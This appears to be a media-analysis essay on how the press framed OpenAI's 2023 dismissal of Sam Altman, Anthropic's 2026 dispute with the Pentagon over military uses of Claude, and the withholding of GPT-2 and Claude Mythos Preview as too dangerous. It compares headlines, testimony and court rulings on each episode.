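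By Monday, other people at OpenAI had given conflicting explanations, which Platformer collected. Sutskever, a director, told staff that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Shear, whom the board had just appointed, denied that it had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

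### How reporters supplied a motive

The first reports had little information. Associated Press (2023) repeated the board's statement and added that a spokesperson had not immediately explained the alleged lack of candour. It suggested no motive, so a coder would answer no to all five frame questions. On the same day, the technology site SiliconANGLE used the headline *AI coup* (2023). "Coup" suggests that somebody seized power illegitimately, although boards normally have the power to dismiss a chief executive. It also implies a struggle between two sides, though nobody yet knew what they disagreed about.

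A day later, the Fortune article *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) compared the dismissal with Steve Jobs's departure from Apple in 1985. Its "leading theory" linked the dismissal to a split in the industry between "accelerationists", who welcome rapid progress in AI, and "doomers", who fear that it could destroy humanity. The article quoted Ron Conway, a well-known investor, who called the decision "irresponsible", and Brockman, who said he was "shocked and saddened", but it included nothing from the board beyond its statement.

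Lichtenberg and Ivanova took their evidence of a dispute over safety from other outlets. An unnamed person had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how to sell products and how to reduce harm. Unnamed employees had told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive in starting new products. These reports are relevant, and Lichtenberg and Ivanova hedged their conclusion. But their account of two camps required putting Altman in one of them. They placed him with the accelerationists based on his enthusiasm at a conference that week, where he had also said that he understood the doomers' concerns.

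The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* describes the reasons for the dismissal as "unclear", and the only evidence it gives about them is "rumours" concerning Altman's side projects as well as safety. Three paragraphs later, it calls the events "the most dramatic manifestation yet" of the divide between doomers and "boomers", the magazine's term for the optimists. The article quotes nobody on the dismissal itself.

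The Economist also offered a commercial explanation for the divide. Doomers tended to be companies with an early lead and proprietary models, and strict regulation might protect them, while boomers tended to be companies that were catching up and preferred open-source software. This is a shrewd point about lobbying, but it does not explain why the board removed Altman. OpenAI was in the lead, so its commercial interests would put Altman among the doomers, and the independent directors who dismissed him owned no shares in the company.

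On Monday, some writers turned from the rival camps to the beliefs behind them. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources, and it was an early funder of research into the long-term dangers of AI. Its reputation had collapsed a year earlier along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent adherent and had defrauded customers. Roberts (2023) opened *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* with the coincidence that both companies had a founder called Sam.

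Roberts's evidence was that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and that Sutskever had led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI. He conceded that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who attacked the board "if" this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). Both qualifications are easy to miss under a headline that already presents the episode as a mark against the movement.

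A Daily Beast opinion piece, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, blamed the firing without qualification on "a reactionary ideology" that it said every member of the coup shared. It cited McCauley's seat on the board of a British effective altruist charity, Toner's earlier job at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement, and Sutskever's effigy. It gave no evidence that D'Angelo, one of the four signatories, shared the ideology. It also cited Shear's fears about AI, though Shear became CEO after the dismissal and had no vote on it.

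The piece also depends on a partial quotation. It quoted Lightcap's statement that the decision was "not made in response to malfeasance" and concluded that the complaint about candour was a pretext, but it left out the rest of the sentence, in which Lightcap also ruled out safety. The full sentence would have given readers as much reason to doubt the ideological explanation as the official one.

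Platformer, also on Monday, was more careful. It set out the conflicting official statements and admitted that it did not know why the board had acted. Its case for the board rested on Altman's conduct as well as on risk, since he was running a nonprofit meant to develop AI cautiously while trying to raise billions for a chip company that might speed it up. It described the board as right to worry but wrong in almost everything it did. This is close to the prudence frame, but that frame requires the company to cite a risk, and the board had not cited one.

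Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) summarised the competing theories about Altman's removal that had appeared by the end of the month. Reuters had suggested that a research advance called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), reportedly able to do basic mathematics, had alarmed people at the company, though other sources doubted this. Several outlets had reported that Altman and Toner had quarrelled over an academic paper in which she criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Altman had allegedly tried to remove her from the board. The article treated the quarrel as a small version of the conflict between cautious and fast development, and concluded that the supporters of speed "appear to have won the day".

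| Source | Leading frame | Voices on the dismissal | Evidence of a safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg and Ivanova | Factional | Conway, Brockman, other outlets' unnamed sources | Reported clashes over pace, products and harm |
| The Economist | Factional, with some race | None | Rumours |
| Roberts | Ideology | Armstrong and a technology writer | Directors' ties and Sutskever's behaviour |
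| The Daily Beast | Ideology | Journalist Kara Swisher, OpenAI representatives | Directors' ties, Shear's opinions |
| Platformer | Closest to prudence | Sutskever, Lightcap, Shear | OpenAI's mission, Altman's outside ventures |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Factional | Other outlets' sources, analyst Benedict Evans | Toner's quarrel with Altman, Q* |

None of these writers had a document or a named witness showing that a safety dispute caused the dismissal. The best evidence was Bloomberg's anonymous source. The other evidence showed that some directors worried about AI, which makes a safety motive plausible but does not prove it.

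### The case that it was about candour and conduct

The directors' accounts came out slowly. Toner gave her first long account on a podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that she rejected speculation about a frightening technical advance and blamed years of dishonesty, including "outright lying to the board". She later gave much the same explanation under oath. A jury watched her recorded testimony in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to trial for allegedly betraying its charitable mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. One example was that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk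 and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

Sutskever's evidence supports the same conclusion. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. Much of his material came from Murati, who described her concerns as "completely management related", Field reported. She complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

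The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately, but this does not establish that Altman had misled anyone. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

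That mixed result produced very different headlines. Bloomberg Law's was *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), although its first sentence said more narrowly that the review had cleared him of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. Fortune (2024) put the "loss of trust" in its headline. Both headlines had a basis in the summary, but only Bloomberg Law's would lead a reader to think that the accusations had failed.

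The summary came from a committee of the board that kept Altman in his job, so it was not a neutral source. According to Robertson and colleagues, Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. But Toner, who had good reason to contradict the review, agreed with its finding that no dispute over a dangerous product or the pace of development had caused the dismissal.

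Altman denies the accusations of dishonesty. At the trial, he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right about Altman.

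By then, journalists had largely turned to the question the board had raised, whether Altman was honest. Axios ran the headline *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and Semafor covered that spring's investigation of Altman under the headline *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). None of the five frames covers a story about a leader's honesty, so a codebook for this case would need a sixth category for personal conduct.

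### The case that safety mattered

Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Keach Hagey's reporting for The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI #12*. In Hagey's account, Altman told directors that a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but Toner found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and nobody told the directors.

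A third example involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Altman allegedly told Murati that the company's lawyers saw no need for the panel to review it, but the head lawyer denied saying so. Sutskever included the episode in his memo based only on Murati's word. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati, who did have first-hand knowledge, answered "No" when asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth about the lawyers' advice, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

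The directors also judged Altman's honesty in light of the technology he was building, and might have tolerated an evasive chief executive for longer at a company where less was at stake. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever said in 2023 that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI", Fortune (2025) reported, quoting an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic.

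Events after the dismissal give some support to the factional reading. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff who had criticised Altman, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever also confirmed that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission, Toner replied to the effect that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Both episodes suggest that some directors put the mission above the company's survival, but they are weak evidence of why the board dismissed Altman, because they concern how to handle the crisis that the dismissal caused.

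Much of the disagreement over whether the removal was "about safety" comes from the phrase having two meanings. Headlines about doomers suggested that the directors wanted to stop a particular model or slow development, which almost everyone who was involved and has spoken publicly denies. The testimony supports the other meaning, that the directors needed a truthful chief executive because they thought the technology was dangerous.

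The deposition also makes it hard to see the four directors as one camp. Sutskever had found Toner's paper "strange" and close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member to publish, and at one point supported removing her from the board. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic. But he did want Altman gone, and had considered it for at least a year while he waited for a board where Altman's friends were not a majority. This was boardroom politics, so the story of a factional fight had some basis, but it was mistaken about what united the faction.

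The ideology frame is weaker, because the complaints that moved the board came largely from Murati, who said that hers were about management, and from Sutskever, whom even Roberts could not confidently place in the effective altruism movement. Toner and McCauley did have links to the movement, which may well have shaped how they saw their duties, but an explanation based on the beliefs of these two directors leaves out the people who supplied the evidence.

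### What the board's silence did

The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but declined to say about what. Readers could not assess the charge, and reporters could not investigate it without a source inside the company. The directors' connections to effective altruism were on public websites, and a journalist could confirm them in an afternoon. This difference probably helps explain why effective altruism became so prominent in the coverage, though no study has tested it.

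Conway, an Altman supporter, was calling the dismissal a coup by Friday night. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Platformer wrote on Monday that the board's silence had made Altman the "protagonist and hero" of the story, and that the official denials had nearly cleared him. If he had done nothing wrong and safety was not the issue, the dismissal looked either petty or secretly ideological.

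Mowshowitz goes further and calls the safety explanation "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies". He has long written about the dangers of AI, so he has an interest in clearing people who share his concerns. His account also leaves out how much journalists and Sutskever contributed to the narrative. Altman's allies took advantage of the safety explanation, but other people had reasons to believe it. Sutskever's remark to staff about building AGI for the benefit of humanity was the first hint of a safety motive from anyone on the board, and within a day Bloomberg's source described a clash over pace and harm.

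Mowshowitz infers from Hagey's reporting that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who still worked at OpenAI and had supplied much of the evidence. If so, the plan failed, because Murati soon publicly supported Altman and was the first to sign the staff letter. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimise its decision before she would stay on as interim chief executive, and did not see that her own support would have legitimised it.

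Speaking up might not have saved the decision. Platformer argued that Altman was too popular for the board to beat, even with better communication. Publishing the board's case would also have exposed its weaknesses. Much of the evidence was second-hand, and WilmerHale found that the directors had neither made a full inquiry nor given Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. But even if the board had still lost, explaining its reasons could have shifted the public argument from doomers to Altman's conduct.

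The correction came late, through Toner's podcast six months after the dismissal, Hagey's reporting after 16 months and the trial testimony after two and a half years. In November 2023, Roberts already expected the affair to make effective altruism less popular, and Platformer wrote that it made AI safety advocates look like "laughingstocks". Nobody has measured how many readers of the first explanation saw the later one.

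### The departures of May 2024

In May 2024, six months after Altman's removal, Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic and publicly accused OpenAI of putting its products ahead of safety. He had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. OpenAI dissolved the team and, later that month, announced a new safety committee with Altman among its leaders.

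The press was skeptical of that announcement. The full headline of Morris (2024), *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, added that the company had angered them "by dismantling the old one", and the first sentence described Altman as taking charge of the safety work weeks after he had dismantled the team doing it. The article framed the events as a conflict between a chief executive and his staff, but it focused on what Altman had done rather than on what his critics believed. Leike had publicly made a specific complaint, so Morris did not need to speculate about the critics' reasons.

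The comparison with 2023 has limits. Leike was resigning, not removing a popular leader, so employees had no reason to campaign against him and investors had much less at stake. He also went to a competitor, so a sceptical reporter could have framed his move as part of a race for talent.

Not everyone who left that month gave the same reason. Sutskever, the team's other leader, testified that he resigned because he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He had some reason to be tactful, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees, but he was blunt about Altman's honesty. Describing his departure as a safety protest goes beyond his own account.

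Reporters can frame even a clear first-person account in different ways. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and left after the company dissolved the team in late 2024. She testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that its mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. The Mendocino Voice presented her as one of three witnesses whose evidence suggested that the company was failing its mission. Lopatto, live-blogging the same testimony for The Verge, noted that Campbell had moved to the policy and readiness teams because she found the work "more interesting", and added, "I also prefer daydreaming to actually working."

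## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by banning the company from government work. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, Anthropic published its reasons in detail. The Defense Department gave a hostile account of the decision, so reporters had a motive from each side and did not have to guess at one.

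### What Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the military relied on Claude before the dispute, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that prohibition and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

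In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in every contract to buy AI. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for opposing fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. He objected to surveillance mainly on principle.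 The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that where it is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up.

Much of the coverage treated Anthropic's refusals over weapons and surveillance as one, though the reasons for them differed. The weapons refusal was a safety limit in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic thought its product might fail. In refusing surveillance uses, Anthropic mostly assumed that the product would work, and was judging what a government should do with it.

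### The ban, and what OpenAI signed

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because the designation implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential.

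At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the movement that some commentators had blamed for Altman's dismissal. Hegseth claimed that Anthropic really wanted "to seize veto power" over military decisions, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

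OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

| | Anthropic's terms | Pentagon's demand | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | Any lawful use | Claims no use that law or department policy reserves for human control |
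| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | Any lawful use | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Enforcement | Contract only | No veto for suppliers | Contract, cloud-only access and safeguards that OpenAI runs |

OpenAI's wording on weapons prohibits only what the government already prohibits itself from doing. OpenAI argues that the contract holds the department to today's rules even if they later change, and that a model available only through the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. The surveillance clause about purchased data, added on 2 March, covers the example Amodei had used. The department therefore seems to have given OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, although a ban on "intentional" surveillance could still allow accidental collection. The department also accepted safeguards under the supplier's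 control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no supplier may restrict a lawful use.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the supply chain risk designation under the other statute, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

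The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Jeong Seung-pil (정승필) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) that it had planned to stop by the end of August but took longer because Claude was built into so many systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

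### Who should decide

Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and should not sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding the models, not from "second-guessing" its military expertise. If the department disagreed, it could buy from another company, and he offered to help it switch.

The best statement of the opposing case is *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), by a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical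 tool creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

This argument has some force because the department depended on Claude. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Michael also testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The argument is strongest on surveillance, because Amodei objected to practices he conceded might be legal, and Congress normally decides whether such practices should stay legal.

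But Thayer's argument is mainly a reason to change suppliers, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. It does not justify making a contractor stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government also conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence that the company could alter Claude once the military had installed it.

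The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might build its own policy preferences into a future model before delivering it, and the majority in Washington found that fear reasonable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at a hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable". Anthropic had cited unreliability as a reason to limit the military's use of Claude, but the judge treated unpredictability as a reason for the military to distrust it.

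### Whose words the reports used

Trump's and Hegseth's political labels spread quickly within the government. The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, said it stood with the president in "rejecting attempts to politicize" national security work. News outlets were more careful, and none of the headlines discussed here called Anthropic "woke" or left-wing in the writer's own voice, even though Allaham and colleagues had found complaints about "woke" AI in right-wing outlets well before the dispute.

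Conservative outlets used a better argument than name-calling. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), on the site Legal Insurrection, adopted the government's position, summarising the ruling as affirming Hegseth's "central point" that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, Fox News quoted its reasoning and reported both the result and another court's opposite ruling in its opening sentence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* put the label in quotation marks and pointed out that Trump had appointed two of the three judges.

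Left-leaning and technology outlets mostly portrayed Anthropic as courageous. Common Dreams, a progressive site, reported that Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to use the technology "however it wants, or else", and highlighted a commentator who praised Anthropic for opposing "autonomous killer robots". PC Gamer's headline described Anthropic as "standing up to" the department. TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’* described Amodei as drawing "a line in the sand" to keep Claude's "safety rails". Readers would learn what Anthropic feared, but little about why a reasonable official might object.

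These articles date from February and the conservative ones from April and September, after judges had given reporters legal arguments to quote. Timing may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between left and right. The left was also divided over Anthropic. In an investigation for The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) counted Anthropic among four companies with an "intimate relationship" with the military, although the president considered the company radically left-wing.

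A label can frame a story even when it is attributed to an official. On 27 February, a Fortune (2026) headline said the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Fortune made clear whose opinion this was, but the headline still turned a disagreement about contract terms into a story about one man's character. The article itself was more useful because it explained that the department denied any intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, so the dispute might come down to how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous".

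In two almost identical reports, Fortune (2026) said Anthropic had rejected demands for "unrestricted use", while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said "wider use". The difference matters because "unrestricted" makes the Pentagon sound reckless, while "wider" makes Anthropic sound fussy. Both phrases also omit the word "lawful", which was the basis of the Pentagon's whole case.

The defence and government technology press often wrote for readers directly affected by the outcome. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, treated the dispute as a software migration. That is useful to anyone running those systems, but it fits none of the five frames and does not explain the dispute. Defense News carried Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), which described the September ruling as "a victory" for Trump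 and the Pentagon, a clear case of the race frame. A month earlier, Kelley (2026) had used the strongest phrase from Lin's ruling in the headline *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A reader who saw only one of these two headlines could easily think the courts had settled the matter.

A few reports did explain the real disagreement, and did so briefly. On 6 March, Fortune (2026) quoted the Pentagon's objection to a supplier that would "insert itself into the chain of command", followed by Amodei's reply that the exceptions he wanted were narrow. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* summarized the dispute in two sentences, saying that the company wanted assurances about surveillance and weapons and that the government rejected any restrictions on grounds of national security. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic*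 (2026) also presented Anthropic's concerns alongside the Pentagon's claim that it has the authority to decide how to use the tool.

The five working categories omit the frame that makes the government's case most clearly, that of a private company overriding elected officials. Hegseth combined it with the ideology frame in a single post, but the two raise different questions. The first is who gave Anthropic a veto, a question about contracts and democracy with serious answers on both sides. The second is whether Anthropic is "woke", which has no bearing on whether Claude can safely choose targets. Amodei partly accepted the second question when he told CBS News that his company was patriotic (Fortune, 2026). His defence was understandable, but it kept attention on the company's loyalties.

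The dispute could also have been covered as a feud between chief executives. The Information published a memo in which Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of its messaging, and the Pentagon's, was "straight up lies". OpenAI claimed that its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's. None of the headlines compared here made that rivalry the main story. A report that did could still have helped readers by comparing the two contracts, but one that only repeated the insults would have hidden the fact that both companies claimed the same two limits.

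### When coverage became evidence

The coverage became part of the dispute. Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic had become an unacceptable risk partly because it was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated those words as direct evidence of retaliation. She noted that nobody in the government had recorded any distrust of Anthropic until the argument became public, and that the ban came the day after Amodei's statement.

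The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and gave it a high-level security clearance. If she is right, publishing a safety reason can itself harm a company whose customer is the government. The next company would then have a motive to refuse quietly, and reporters would have less information.

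### Who responded

The best-documented reactions came from businesses. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express fear, confusion or doubt, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own court filings, and the company had good reason to emphasise the damage. The customers were reacting to the government's ban, so their responses don't show whether they agreed with Anthropic's refusal. The government countered that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Lin attributed the rise to her order suspending the ban.

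Outside groups also took sides in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Thayer's institute says it filed the only brief supporting the government. The range of supporters makes "radical left" a poor description of Anthropic's side, but people who file briefs are organised and choose to take part, so their briefs don't show what the public thought. A pollster would have to put both arguments to a representative sample to learn that. App downloads and cancelled subscriptions are not a substitute, because people also try or abandon a product for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

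## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026, while still fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, citing its hacking ability. Some commentators approved of the caution. Others remembered that OpenAI had held back a language model called GPT-2 in 2019, and suspected that both companies had found an easy way to make a product sound powerful. These two cases are a good test of this marketing frame because outsiders eventually examined both models.

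### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, introduced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a headline, it could write a plausible news story, complete with invented quotations. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the release of only a version less than a tenth that size, because the company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research group citing safety to keep AI work secret.

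OpenAI's wording was tentative. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to gain time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

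OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May and a third, about half the size of the full model, in August. Meanwhile, it shared the biggest versions with selected research partners. It published the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A survey by its partners at Cornell University had also suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version.

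OpenAI qualified its finding on misuse by noting that it could not know about every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed.

By then OpenAI was also losing control of the technology. In August it said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University put their own version online that month, and the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. A senior OpenAI employee, interviewed under a pseudonym for Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release. The full release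 is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had decided its original fear was mistaken. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, gives several other reasons for the release, including what the company had learned about beneficial uses.

### How "not sure" became "too dangerous"

The headlines were much firmer than the announcement. Bailey's *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good* records a TechCrunch headline that ended with "It's Considered too Dangerous to Release". TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* used nearly the same words. Wired used "Too Dangerous to Make Public", which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* pointedly called the magazine's interpretation of OpenAI's statements. In The Verge, James Vincent (2019) quoted a headline about an AI "so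 powerful it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity".

OpenAI did not call GPT-2 too dangerous in its announcement. The phrase is defensible as a paraphrase of the decision, since a laboratory that withholds a model for fear of misuse does in some sense consider it too dangerous to release, but it is misleading as a description of the model. The Next Web explained that OpenAI had not found GPT-2 dangerous but was unsure it was safe, and that it worried more about text generators in general than about this one. The site offered a dull alternative headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator", which is not quite fair either because it omits the decision, the unusual part of the news.

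The Next Web held OpenAI partly responsible for the headlines. OpenAI had sent selected journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing such systems, which made it easy to mistake a general worry for a finding about GPT-2. The site also thought most of the reporting beneath the headlines was quite deep. But many people see only the headlines, which presented OpenAI's precaution as a discovery that GPT-2 was dangerous.

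### What researchers accused OpenAI of

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the GPT-2 announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI" in a post that Packt Hub reproduced. He said that the work was good, that withholding it made it seem more important while preventing anyone from replicating it, and that the company got to talk about saving the world. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the theory behind the accusation, which was that OpenAI knew a story about dangerous AI would attract more coverage, and that coverage would increase the perceived value of its safety work.

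OpenAI's handling of the press made this more believable. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained in a post quoted by The Next Web that journalists had been able to see the large model but no researchers he knew of had. OpenAI had also set an embargo, under which journalists agreed not to publish before a certain time, so the stories appeared together. Embargoes are routine in science news, but they give reporters little chance to find critics who have tested the product.

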